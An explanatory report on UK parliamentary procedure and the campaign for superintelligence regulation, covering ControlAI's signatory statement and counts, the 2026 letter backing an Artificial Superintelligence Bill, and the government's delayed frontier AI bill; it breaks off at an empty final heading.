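# From pledges to law: UK parliamentary activity on superintelligence

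## How the UK Parliament turns a proposal into law

Superintelligence is AI that would surpass human abilities in every area, though UK texts define it in different ways. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before the 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. Binding regulation imposes legal duties, with penalties for breach, whereas a company can drop a voluntary commitment without breaking any law.

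ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, wants a ban on developing superintelligence because it regards the technology as an extinction risk. It has briefed more than 150 UK parliamentarians since November 2024, and over 100 have signed its campaign statement to ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

Changing what an AI company must do requires an Act of Parliament, and often regulations that ministers make under it, so neither the signatures nor the promise has that effect.

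### The stages of a bill

Parliament has two Houses. Voters elect the members of the House of Commons (MPs), while most members of the House of Lords (peers) are appointed for life. Ministers sit in both Houses. A backbencher is a member who is neither a minister nor a spokesperson for an opposition party. Parliament works in sessions that normally last about a year, though the last one ran from 2024 into 2026.

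A bill is a proposal for a new law, and it can start in either House. At first reading, a member formally presents the bill without debate. At second reading, the House debates its general principles and decides whether it should proceed. Members propose amendments to the wording at committee stage and again at report stage. At third reading, the House accepts or rejects the whole text. The bill then goes through the same stages in the other House, and the first House must consider any changes made there. The bill may go back and forth several times, an exchange called ping-pong. Once both Houses agree on the wording, the bill receives Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, and "becomes law" (UK Parliament, *Bill stages*).

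An Act does not always take effect when it becomes law. An Act with no commencement provision applies from Royal Assent, according to Erskine May's *Commencement*, part of the standard manual of parliamentary procedure. But a bill may leave the date to a minister, and may set different arrangements for different clauses, so some clauses wait for years. Section 15 of the Care Act 2014 created a lifetime cap on what people pay for social care, and no government has brought it into force. In July 2026 the Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch*, a running commentary by a charity that studies Parliament, discussed that case alongside a more recent one. A minister had signed an order to start new prisoner-release rules on 2 September, and within weeks the government announced that it meant to pause them. The House of Lords Library estimated in 2022 that 480 Acts from 1960 to 2020 contained at least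 one provision that had never come fully into force. The courts ruled in 1995 that ministers may not lawfully decide never to commence a provision, but no court can commence one itself.

Many Acts also leave the detail to secondary legislation, the regulations that ministers make under powers in the Act. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve these regulations but can rarely amend them. An Act on AI could therefore become law before a minister has defined which models it covers.

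### Why control of time decides most outcomes

Every bill faces the same stages, but most do not become law, mainly because of how the Commons allocates its time. Under the standing orders, the written rules of the House, "government business shall have precedence at every sitting", apart from listed exceptions. UK Parliament's *Order ID:144*, which sets out successive versions of the rule, has that wording from 1967.

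Ministers can therefore find debating time for their own bills. They can also ask the House to agree a programme motion, which sets when debate on a bill must end, and they usually have the votes to pass it. Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*, a page on an independent tracking site, records that every government bill since 1986 has passed second reading. If the session ends before a bill has passed, ministers can ask to carry it over into the next one, but backbenchers cannot do this with their own bills.

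MPs can take control of the Commons timetable from the government if a majority votes to do so. In 2019 they twice voted to give backbench bills priority on days normally reserved for government business, and passed two Acts aimed at preventing the UK from leaving the European Union without a deal. The government then had no majority of its own. A government with a secure majority is unlikely to lose control of the timetable in this way.

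### Private members' bills and sitting Fridays

A private member's bill is a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister. Its main purpose cannot be new taxes or higher public spending. The Commons has three kinds of private member's bill.

Ballot bills come from a lottery at the start of each session, in which 20 MPs win the right to introduce a bill with priority for debate. Labour International's *Results of Ballot* (2026) lists the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne first in the May 2026 draw, which gave him first choice of a day. Any MP who gives notice can introduce a presentation bill, but does so without making a speech.

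The Ten Minute Rule gives one backbencher a prominent slot, just after question time on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, to speak for ten minutes and ask the House for leave to introduce a bill. One opponent may reply at similar length, and both speak without interruption. If no one objects, the House grants leave without a vote, and the MP names a Friday for second reading. At that point the bill may consist of only a title and a one-sentence description. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) notes that a bill can make no progress at second reading unless its sponsor has had it printed by then, and that an MP who mainly wants publicity is unlikely to do so. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* describes such bills as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". Leave to introduce a bill is therefore weak evidence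 that the House agrees with it.

The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills, from 9.30am to 2.30pm, about 65 hours in all. On the first seven Fridays, ballot bills come first, and according to UK Parliament's *Debating Private Members' Bills in the House of Commons*, only the top seven in the ballot are guaranteed a debate. From the eighth Friday, the House gives priority to bills that have already advanced, and second readings come last. MPs cannot propose a Ten Minute Rule bill until after the fifth Wednesday of the session, and these bills are near the back of the queue on any of the Fridays.

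Even the first bill in the queue can run out of time. Private members' bills have no programme motion to timetable the debate, and by custom the Speaker sets no limit on speeches, so one or two opponents can talk until 2.30pm. Supporters can stop them only by passing a closure motion, which ends the debate and needs at least 100 MPs to vote for it. That is hard to achieve on a Friday, when most MPs are in their constituencies.

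At 2.30pm the clerk reads out the titles of bills lower on the list that the House has not reached. If any MP calls out "Object", the bill goes no further that day and its sponsor names another Friday, when an MP can object again. This can continue until the session ends and the bill lapses. A copy of the official record on Westminster Brief shows that on one such afternoon in 2025, MPs objected to bills on quantitative easing, rivers and lakes, and an inquiry into Gaza. The House postponed all of them without a debate or vote.

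Often the objection comes from the government. *Private members' bills*, an explainer by the think tank the Institute for Government, says that whips, the MPs who organise their party's votes, now object less automatically than they did, so more bills get through second reading without debate. It is still rare for a bill to pass this way. Ministers also have a later veto. A bill that involves new public spending needs a money resolution before a committee can consider its clauses, and only the government can move one. A bill to set up an AI regulator would almost certainly need one.

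The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* gives figures for each session, drawing on the House of Commons Library. The totals below add up its figures for the sessions from 2010 to 2024.

| Type of bill | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot bills | 220 | 83 | 38% |
| Presentation bills | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| Lords private members' bills | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Ten Minute Rule bills | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |
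| All | 2,520 | 110 | 4.4% |

The last Ten Minute Rule bill to become law in that period dates from the 2017–19 session. MPs introduced 254 more in the sessions from 2019 to 2024, and none became law. Figures for the session that began in 2024 are less complete. A ministerial answer of 6 January 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026), lists four Commons private members' bills, of any kind, that had received Royal Assent by then. They concern pet imports, attacks on livestock by dogs, liability in the space industry, and absent voting in Scotland and Wales.

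The 38% success rate for ballot bills probably overstates the chances of a contested proposal. Some of the successful bills are "handout" bills, which departments draft and give to a willing backbencher, so they have government support from the start. Sir Desmond Swayne has advised choosing a bill of very limited scope that almost nobody opposes, because the main obstacle is lack of time. A ban on a technology in which large companies are investing heavily does not fit that description.

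Bills are rarely defeated outright in a vote. The exception in 2026 was a private member's bill to allow assisted dying, which had drawn far more public attention than anything on AI. It had passed the Commons in 2025 but run out of time in the Lords. Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP who came second in the ballot, brought it back in June 2026. Its high place in the ballot secured it a vote at second reading in September, when MPs rejected it (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). The vote was 286 to 270, according to Zhu (2026, *Assisted dying bill’s defeat is a victory for human dignity*).

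A private member's bill that fails can still lead the government to legislate. When one MP objected to Wera Hobhouse's bill on upskirting in 2018, the outcry led ministers to take up the measure, which became the Voyeurism (Offences) Act 2019. McKee, in *Are private members' bills the best way to decide difficult issues?*, cites the case as an example of the campaigning value of these bills. However, this route to legislation depends on the government taking up the measure, and the upskirting bill was narrow and popular.

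### What else can oblige ministers to act

Members have other ways to press ministers, and most of them produce an answer, on the record, and nothing more.

- A written question calls for a written reply, which MPs can expect within seven days by convention, though UK Parliament notes that no rule sets a date for ordinary ones. An MP can also name the day for a reply, with at least two days' notice.
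- An oral question makes a minister answer in the chamber, in front of other members.
- A Question for Short Debate, a Lords procedure, obliges a minister to reply to a time-limited debate, which ends without a vote.
- An amendment to a government bill can make a minister defend the existing text and, if members press it to a vote and win, changes the bill. The government can still ask the Commons to reverse a change that the Lords have made.
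- A report from a select committee, a cross-party group that examines policy, calls for a published government response, by convention within two months. Ministers are free to reject every recommendation.

Enforcement is mild even where a deadline exists. In a letter accompanying UK Parliament's *Government Response* to a committee report on written questions, Lucy Powell, then Leader of the House of Commons, said she had written to all Cabinet members to remind them to answer on time.

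Unlike the other items on the list, amendments can become law. They also avoid the queue for Friday debating time because they are attached to a bill for which the government has already found time. However, the minister in charge of the bill normally has a Commons majority to vote them down.

### A scale of commitment

Support for regulating superintelligence can range from a name on a web page to a duty companies must obey. This table lists seven steps, from the least demanding to the one with the most practical force.

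| Step | What it involves | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signing a general statement | A member endorses an aim, with no legal text attached | None |
| 2. Asking or speaking | A member raises the matter in Parliament and may draw a reply from a minister | None |
| 3. Signing a letter for a named bill | A member asks the government to back a particular proposal | None |
| 4. Sponsoring a bill or amendment | A member puts their name to a proposal that Parliament can consider | None |
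| 5. Voting for it | A member helps to carry the text to its next stage | None until the bill is an Act |
| 6. Enactment | Both Houses agree and the bill receives Royal Assent | The text is law, though its duties may not yet apply |
| 7. Regulations in force | Ministers commence the Act and make any regulations it needs | Companies must comply or face penalties |

The difference between the first and third steps is easy to miss in news coverage. Someone who signs a general statement can still oppose any particular bill. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers went further and signed a letter asking the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, one of the measures covered in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The letter had no more legal force than a general statement, but it committed its signatories to a specific remedy.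 *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that a ban was not the right approach.

The fourth step can take a lot of work or very little. An MP may spend months drafting a bill or simply add their name to a colleague's amendment, which UK Parliament's *How to guides* present as a way to show support.

The order is rough in other ways too. A member who questions ministers persistently may care more than one who signs a letter once, and a speech counts as support only if it backs the proposal. Most private members' bills never reach a vote, and peers cannot vote on a bill that is still in the Commons, so a member who has never voted to restrict superintelligence may never have had the chance.

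## What parliamentarians signed, and how many

ControlAI asks politicians to sign a four-sentence statement with no legal text attached, so signing is the least demanding step on the scale above. The wording does commit signatories to something, but to less than press reports, and at times ControlAI itself, have claimed.

### The four sentences

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This is accurate, because many of them signed a short warning from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, in May 2023. A politician can agree that they did so without believing that AI could kill everyone. Those experts also did not endorse the other three sentences of ControlAI's statement by signing the warning. California Insider corrected its article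 *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* after describing the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as backers of ControlAI's campaign, when they had signed the Center for AI Safety's text.

When the former Conservative minister Lord Goldsmith signed in November 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced that he was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI". That may well be his view, but it is stronger than the sentence he signed.

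In the second sentence, signatories praise specialised AI, such as systems used in science and medicine, as helpful to growth, innovation and public services. Hardly anyone in Parliament would dispute this. The sentence probably makes the rest easier to sign because it distinguishes the campaign's target from the AI that ministers want hospitals and businesses to adopt.

The third claim is the boldest: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Because it uses "would" rather than "could", a politician who thinks superintelligence might be safe if companies built it carefully should, strictly, not sign. But it doesn't define superintelligence, give a date or probability, or explain how the harm would come about. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines the term as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The security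 claim follows almost automatically from that definition, but it is more debatable if superintelligence means, say, software that outperforms experts at most office work.

Only the fourth sentence contains a request. Signatories say the UK can gain the benefits of AI and reduce the risks if it keeps its promise of "binding regulation" for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise before the 2024 election. The sentence does not name a bill or regulator, set a deadline, or specify which systems count as the most powerful. A licensing scheme, a duty to test models before release, or a law making the companies' existing voluntary commitments compulsory would each satisfy the request.

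The third sentence is also about AI that does not yet exist, while the fourth is about the most powerful systems at any given time, which companies are already selling. A superintelligent system would be among the most powerful when someone built it, so the rules would cover it. The statement does not give enough detail to tell whether they would stop anyone building it.

### Why a signature is not a vote for a ban

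ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence, but its UK statement does not call for one. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada, legislators declare that their country should negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". A ban is also the first stated purpose of the group's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the UK. The softer wording of the UK statement allowed Labour MPs to sign it without asking their own government for anything beyond what their party had already promised.

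People who signed the same four sentences have since called for quite different things. Viscount Camrose, AI minister in the last Conservative government, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, along with testing and off switches, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. A signatory writing in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as the regulator, under a bill narrow enough to let specialised AI develop freely. The Labour peer Baroness Berger told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat, setting guardrails and investing seriously in Britain's own AI.

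Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, argued in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article for the defence think tank RUSI, that the UK should prohibit the development of superintelligence on British soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He cited a text he had signed in 2025 with Hinton, Bengio and more than 800 others, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely and the public consents. That he relied on this text rather than the ControlAI statement is fairly good evidence that the ControlAI statement does not amount to a call for a ban.

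News coverage has included demands that are not in the text parliamentarians signed. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* lists global agreements to limit superintelligence, mandatory testing standards and an independent watchdog for AI in the public sector. Campaigners may want all of these.

### How the count grew

In early November 2025, about a year into its briefings, ControlAI announced 85 supporters. It had 90 by 11 November, and in December it passed 100, the figure reported in the news. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), gave a total of more than 110 up to January in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. The total was 125 by 5 May 2026, according to an Effective Altruism Forum study co-written by the forum user lgonza. Ahmed gave "more than 125" on 30 July, and ControlAI's home page showed "over 125" in August. Recruitment seems to have slowed after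 the spring, though the rounded figures could hide a few new names.

Of the 125 parliamentarians who had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 sat in the UK Parliament. The other 32 sat in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly, whose members cannot vote on bills before the Commons or the Lords. The claim that more than 100 UK parliamentarians have signed is correct, but it depends on counting these 32. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, so some of the 32 may since have lost their seats or stood down.

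ControlAI's public list had 120 people on it in May 2026, not counting a duplicate entry for the Labour MP Kim Johnson: 44 MPs, 44 peers, 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, nine of the Senedd and seven of the Northern Ireland Assembly. That is five fewer than the total in the study. On the page, ControlAI invites politicians to get in touch if they are willing to have their name and face shown, so a few supporters may have preferred not to be listed, or the page may have been out of date.

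The Commons has 650 seats, so 44 MPs are 6.8% of the House. The Lords has no fixed size, but 44 peers would be between 5% and 6% of a membership of 750 to 850. Across the two Houses, both the 88 named people and the study's count of 93 are roughly one member in 16.

Some of those peers may no longer sit in the Lords. Lord Browne wrote his article as he retired. Viscount Camrose and Earl Howe, among others, sat as hereditary peers, and in 2024 the government introduced a bill to end hereditary peers' right to sit. ControlAI's total is best read as the number of people who signed while in office, which may be higher than the number now able to vote.

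### Who signed

ControlAI's supporters are cross-party, as it says, but they are spread unevenly across the parties. The list doesn't show MPs' parties, so this table sorts the 44 named MPs by the party for which they won their seats in July 2024.

| Party | MPs on the list | MPs elected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Green Party | 4 | 4 | 100% |
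| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

More than half of the signatories are Labour MPs, though they make up a small fraction of the party's MPs. Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 signed. Only four of the 193 MPs from the two largest opposition parties did, and none from Reform UK. The 25 Labour signatories matter most for legislation because the government controls the Commons through its Labour majority, but they are far too few to defeat it in a vote.

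At least 15 of the 44 peers on the list sat as Conservatives, so the party is much better represented among the peers than among the MPs. Two bishops signed, as did Baroness Cass, a paediatrician.

Many signatories have held senior posts, though most no longer do. Besides Lord Browne and Viscount Camrose, the list includes Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary; Baroness Evans, a former Leader of the Lords; and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. Anneliese Dodds attended Cabinet under Keir Starmer until she resigned in 2025. People with this background know how government works and get press coverage, but they no longer decide what goes into a government bill.

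Neither Andy Burnham nor his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is on the May list. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, congratulates Narayan on a post that now brings him to Cabinet. The two men's absence from the list is weak evidence about what either thinks, because ministers must support government policy in public, and a minister who signed would be criticising colleagues for not keeping a promise. Burnham also formed his government after ControlAI published the May list, so a backbencher who signed in 2025 could since have become a minister. The devolved governments are a partial exception, since Naomi Long, who became Northern Ireland's justice minister in 2024, is among the supporters.

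Companies have had far more contact with ministers than the campaign has. By lgonza's count, official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. As the study rightly notes, meeting interested parties is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. The comparison is also uneven, because ControlAI was mainly trying to meet backbenchers and peers.

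### How the campaign compares with others

The same study, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, is the most detailed assessment of the sign-up campaign, but it is not independent. lgonza and a co-author belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff, and ControlAI was able to comment on the draft. They disclose this at the start. Their figures on the campaign come from ControlAI's impact report, its website and conversations with its staff.

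The study found that about three staff working on Parliament had gathered 125 signatures in 16 months, or 94 a year, about 31 for each member of staff. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after being briefed. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield fewer than 80 signatures, so 40 or more people seem to have signed by email or before anyone had briefed them, which suggests that some needed little persuasion. The study estimates that constituents' emails account for perhaps five to ten of those signatures.

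To judge whether 94 a year is fast, the study compares it with the rates of eight other British campaigns that were well known and fairly successful. Zero Hour, which asks members to back a climate and nature bill, gained the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected 412 MPs' signatures on a motion for a climate law in three and a half years, and some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. On these figures ControlAI ranks at or near the top for speed, and the study adds that it began with no insiders, celebrities or existing public concern to draw on. But the comparison favours ControlAI, because its total includes 32 devolved members, while Zero Hour and the People's Pledge counted only members at Westminster.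 Without the devolved members, ControlAI's rate falls to about 70 a year, still well ahead of Zero Hour's. Counting MPs alone, it falls to about 35, well behind the People's Pledge. Several of the remaining comparisons involve councillors, voters or membership of parliamentary groups, and are too loose to be very informative.

The study also puts ControlAI's request in the same high-commitment class as Zero Hour's. That seems inconsistent with its own scale, which gives publicly backing specific legislation as the example of a high-commitment request. Unlike Zero Hour's supporters, ControlAI's signatories do not back a named bill. Still, the request was not trivial, because the subject was new to most of them and some may have risked looking eccentric.

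The study's estimate that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians also looks too high. It implies a total of roughly 1,400 parliamentarians, but the Commons, the Lords and the three devolved legislatures had about 1,700 members between them in early 2026, so the share is closer to 7%.

lgonza and the co-author are candid about what they could not establish. They cannot separate ControlAI's method from its skill in carrying it out, or tell how many of these politicians would have reached the same view anyway as AI became more prominent in the news. They also write that sign-ups are not policy impact, and that many campaigns stall between winning support in Parliament and changing the law. Their recommendation that donors give ControlAI more money therefore rests on a step the data do not cover. The study is decent evidence that a small team can collect signatures quickly by asking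 for meetings. Whether the signatures are worth much is a separate matter.

### The letter of 11 September 2026

ControlAI published the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers three days after the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the letter came soon after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic estimated a more than 10% chance that future superintelligent AI could kill all humans.

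The signatories asked the Prime Minister to support the bill, which would ban building superintelligence in the UK. They also asked him to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". The campaign statement makes neither request. It has no international element, and its one request could be met by a law that let companies keep trying to build superintelligence under supervision.

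Stan, citing the *Guardian*'s first report of the letter, says that fifteen of the signatories were former ministers and that they came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among other parties. Stan names five people besides Sobel, four of whom were on ControlAI's list in May: Lord Butler, Lord Goldsmith, John McDonnell of Labour and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The fifth, the broadcaster Baroness (Floella) Benjamin, was not on the list. So at least among its best-known names, the letter drew heavily but not exclusively on existing supporters.

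The letter's 70 signatories were all MPs and peers, so they should be compared with the 93 statement signatories at Westminster rather than with all 125 supporters. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of the 93 had moved from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because at least one letter signatory was not on the May list, and there may be others.

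A supporter of the statement could be missing from the letter for several reasons. Some surely think a ban goes too far. Others may not have seen the letter in time, since it appeared within days of the bill, whereas ControlAI gathered signatures for the statement over 16 months, mostly through individual meetings. Some had left Parliament, and some may have joined the government and lost the freedom to sign.

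The letter shows that at least 70 members, about one in 20 across the two Houses, were willing to ask the Prime Minister for a ban by name. That is a small minority, but a larger one than anyone could have assumed from the wording of the campaign statement.

The government rejected the ban, but Burnham has since moved closer to the signatories on international action. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the select committee chairs who question the Prime Minister, that nations must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A country could accept that principle and still let its companies build superintelligence if it believed the companies could control it.

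## The government's promised frontier AI bill

ControlAI's signatories ask the government to keep its promise, so the exact wording of that promise matters. Labour made it firmly in its June 2024 manifesto and more tentatively in the King's Speech a month later. The government left AI out of the next King's Speech, and by 6 December 2026 it had not published a frontier AI bill, even in draft.

### The manifesto

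The promise comes from *Kickstart economic growth*, the chapter on the economy in the Labour Party's manifesto. Labour said it would keep the development and use of AI safe by introducing "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI ...". In the same sentence, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

Labour's use of the word "binding" ruled out another round of voluntary commitments, and its limiting of the rules to a "handful" of companies reassured everyone else who builds or uses AI. The party did not say what those companies would have to do, who would check, or when the rules would start, and it did not mention superintelligence or extinction. The sentence appears in a passage about helping regulators keep up with new technology and approve products faster, just after a promise to remove planning barriers to data centres. Labour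 never promised a law specifically about superintelligence, though a law on the most powerful models would apply to the companies that worry ControlAI's supporters.

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had been more specific. In February 2024 he said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test results, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The code would have been binding but modest, because a duty to disclose alarming results would not by itself have stopped a company from releasing the model.

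### Two King's Speeches

The King's Speech, written by ministers and read out by the monarch at the start of each parliamentary session, sets out the government's plans for legislation. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) was delivered on 17 July, less than two weeks after Labour took office. In it, the promise became an undertaking to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" people developing the most powerful models.

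The biggest change in wording was that Labour had said it would introduce regulation, and ministers now said only that they would try to. The word "appropriate" also left them free to decide later that very little was needed. The change from "binding regulation" to "requirements" matters less, since requirements in an Act are binding anyway. If anything, coverage became slightly wider, because the manifesto referred to a handful of companies, whereas the speech referred to "those working to develop" the models, which could include a university laboratory or a start-up.

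The published text gives the name of each planned bill in square brackets after the sentence announcing it. Bills on buses, football and water companies are named this way, but no name follows the sentence on AI. This is not conclusive, because the promise to charge VAT on private school fees had no bill beside it either, and the government put that into law within a year. But the supporting documents also suggest that no AI bill was planned. The Institute for Government counted 40 bills in the speech and the accompanying memorandum. Allnutt, Given and colleagues (2024), who are lawyers, reviewed the 104 pages of briefing notes and found two references to AI, neither of which suggested that a bill was coming. *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (Reuters, 2024) reported that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws".

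There was no King's Speech in 2025 because the parliamentary session ran into 2026. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), which opened the 2026–27 session on 13 May, did not mention AI. The contents page of the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) lists 37 bills, three of them in draft, and none is an AI bill. The closest is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the security of essential and digital services. Ministers also planned a Regulating for Growth Bill to reduce "the burden of unnecessary regulation".

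Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, compared the wording of the manifesto with that of the 2024 speech and called the later version "somewhat more tentative". He also observed that the government had spread its data and technology measures across many bills, on subjects such as policing and health. Some of those bills will affect how public bodies use AI, but that is different from placing duties on the companies that build the most powerful models.

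The government can still introduce a bill that it left out of a King's Speech, as the Institute for Government points out, and both speeches contain the customary line that "other measures will be laid before you". Labour set itself no deadline in the manifesto, and this Parliament can last until 2029. Ministers can therefore say they have not yet broken the promise. They can also say they have acted on the other half of the manifesto sentence. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described himself as the minister who had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

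### The delays and the reasons for them

Ministers have given some reasons for the delays in public. Journalists have reported others from unnamed sources, and those deserve less confidence.

In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration. That explanation was plausible. In the same month the UK joined the US in declining to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, although the government gave other reasons. Almost all the companies that a frontier AI bill would regulate are American, so any version risked a dispute with the US government.

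Kyle gave a different reason in June 2025, this time on the record. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, drawing on his *Guardian* interview, reports that the government postponed the bill by at least a year while it prepared a broader one covering both safety and copyright. The broader bill would not be ready for the next King's Speech, which sources then expected in about May 2026. Labour had originally planned a narrow bill on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

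The wider bill was harder to write. AI companies train their models on books, music and journalism, and the government had favoured letting them do so unless the copyright owner opted out. Writers and artists objected strongly. A narrow safety bill needed an agreement with a few developers about testing, but the wider bill also needed a settlement between the technology and creative industries. By putting both issues in one bill, ministers made the safety rules wait for the settlement of a largely unrelated copyright dispute.

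The copyright dispute continued after Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. On 18 March 2026 the government said that it "no longer has a preferred option" on copyright (Paterson, 2026, *AI copyright opt-out scrapped as UK Government seeks more time for reform*). That month the news site PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials no longer expected an AI bill in the May King's Speech and that any changes to the law might slip into 2027. Kendall's department stated its position on copyright publicly, but the link between that position and the missing bill rests on what officials told a newspaper.

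The copyright explanation is also incomplete. If copyright had been the only obstacle, ministers could have returned to the narrow bill once the wider one stalled. There is no sign that they did, which suggests they had lost enthusiasm for the safety provisions too, whether because of the US or for another reason.

Changes of minister probably delayed the bill as well, although nobody in government has given them as a reason. Kyle held the job for 14 months and Kendall for ten. In July 2026, Kendall and the Prime Minister who had appointed her left their posts and her department ceased to exist, all within days.

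### The plan for compulsory testing

A *Guardian* article of 18 September 2026, "A critical moment", reported that ministers under Keir Starmer had explored compulsory testing of AI models before release, and that the work had lapsed.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) currently tests new models because the companies agree to it. A legal duty would have made testing a condition of release. It would have gone further than the code Kyle described in 2024, which concerned the results of whatever tests a company chose to run. It would also have met the request in the ControlAI statement.

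The government reportedly explored the idea without proposing it, and a newspaper's account of private discussions is weaker evidence than a consultation paper would be. But if the account is right, the government had a specific policy in mind at some point, and the promise did not fail simply for lack of ideas about what to put in the bill. The idea has since lost support. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

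### Burnham's reorganisation

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was three years old and responsible for the promised bill. Industry groups had anticipated this. The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026) describes an open letter that the trade body techUK and the Startup Coalition published two days before he took office.

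The UK Government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) gave the official reason for the changes, that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in the departments where they can have the most effect. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Several digital responsibilities went to the culture department. According to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*, AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. A new AI Taskforce was to drive the overall approach.

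Narayan kept the AI brief. He had been a minister at DSIT since September 2025 and now works from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. He is the first minister with only the AI brief to attend cabinet, but he is a minister of state and does not run a department. Burnham seems to have had doubts about the post. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports him saying that others had to persuade him to have a cabinet minister dedicated to AI.

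Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. He resigned as science minister on the day Burnham took office, citing personal reasons, and offered to keep advising in what he called "a non-ministerial capacity", according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026). Because he is no longer a minister, he does not answer for the government in the House of Lords, so other members must put questions about the taskforce to Narayan or another minister. A select committee could still invite Vallance to give evidence.

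Opinion on the changes was mixed. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that the Prime Minister had reshaped technology policy in a week, though little of it was among his stated priorities of the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. The Institute for Government argued that DSIT had been one of the rare new departments with a clear logic, and that most of the changes restored the arrangements that existed before it.

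The reorganisation could both help and hinder the bill. Responsibility for AI now sits closer to the Prime Minister, and on 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, so he could get a bill drafted quickly if he wanted one. But no secretary of state now has both AI as a main responsibility and a department to prepare the legislation. Reynolds, whose department has an interest in AI, opposes a new law.

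### What Narayan announced on 12 October 2026

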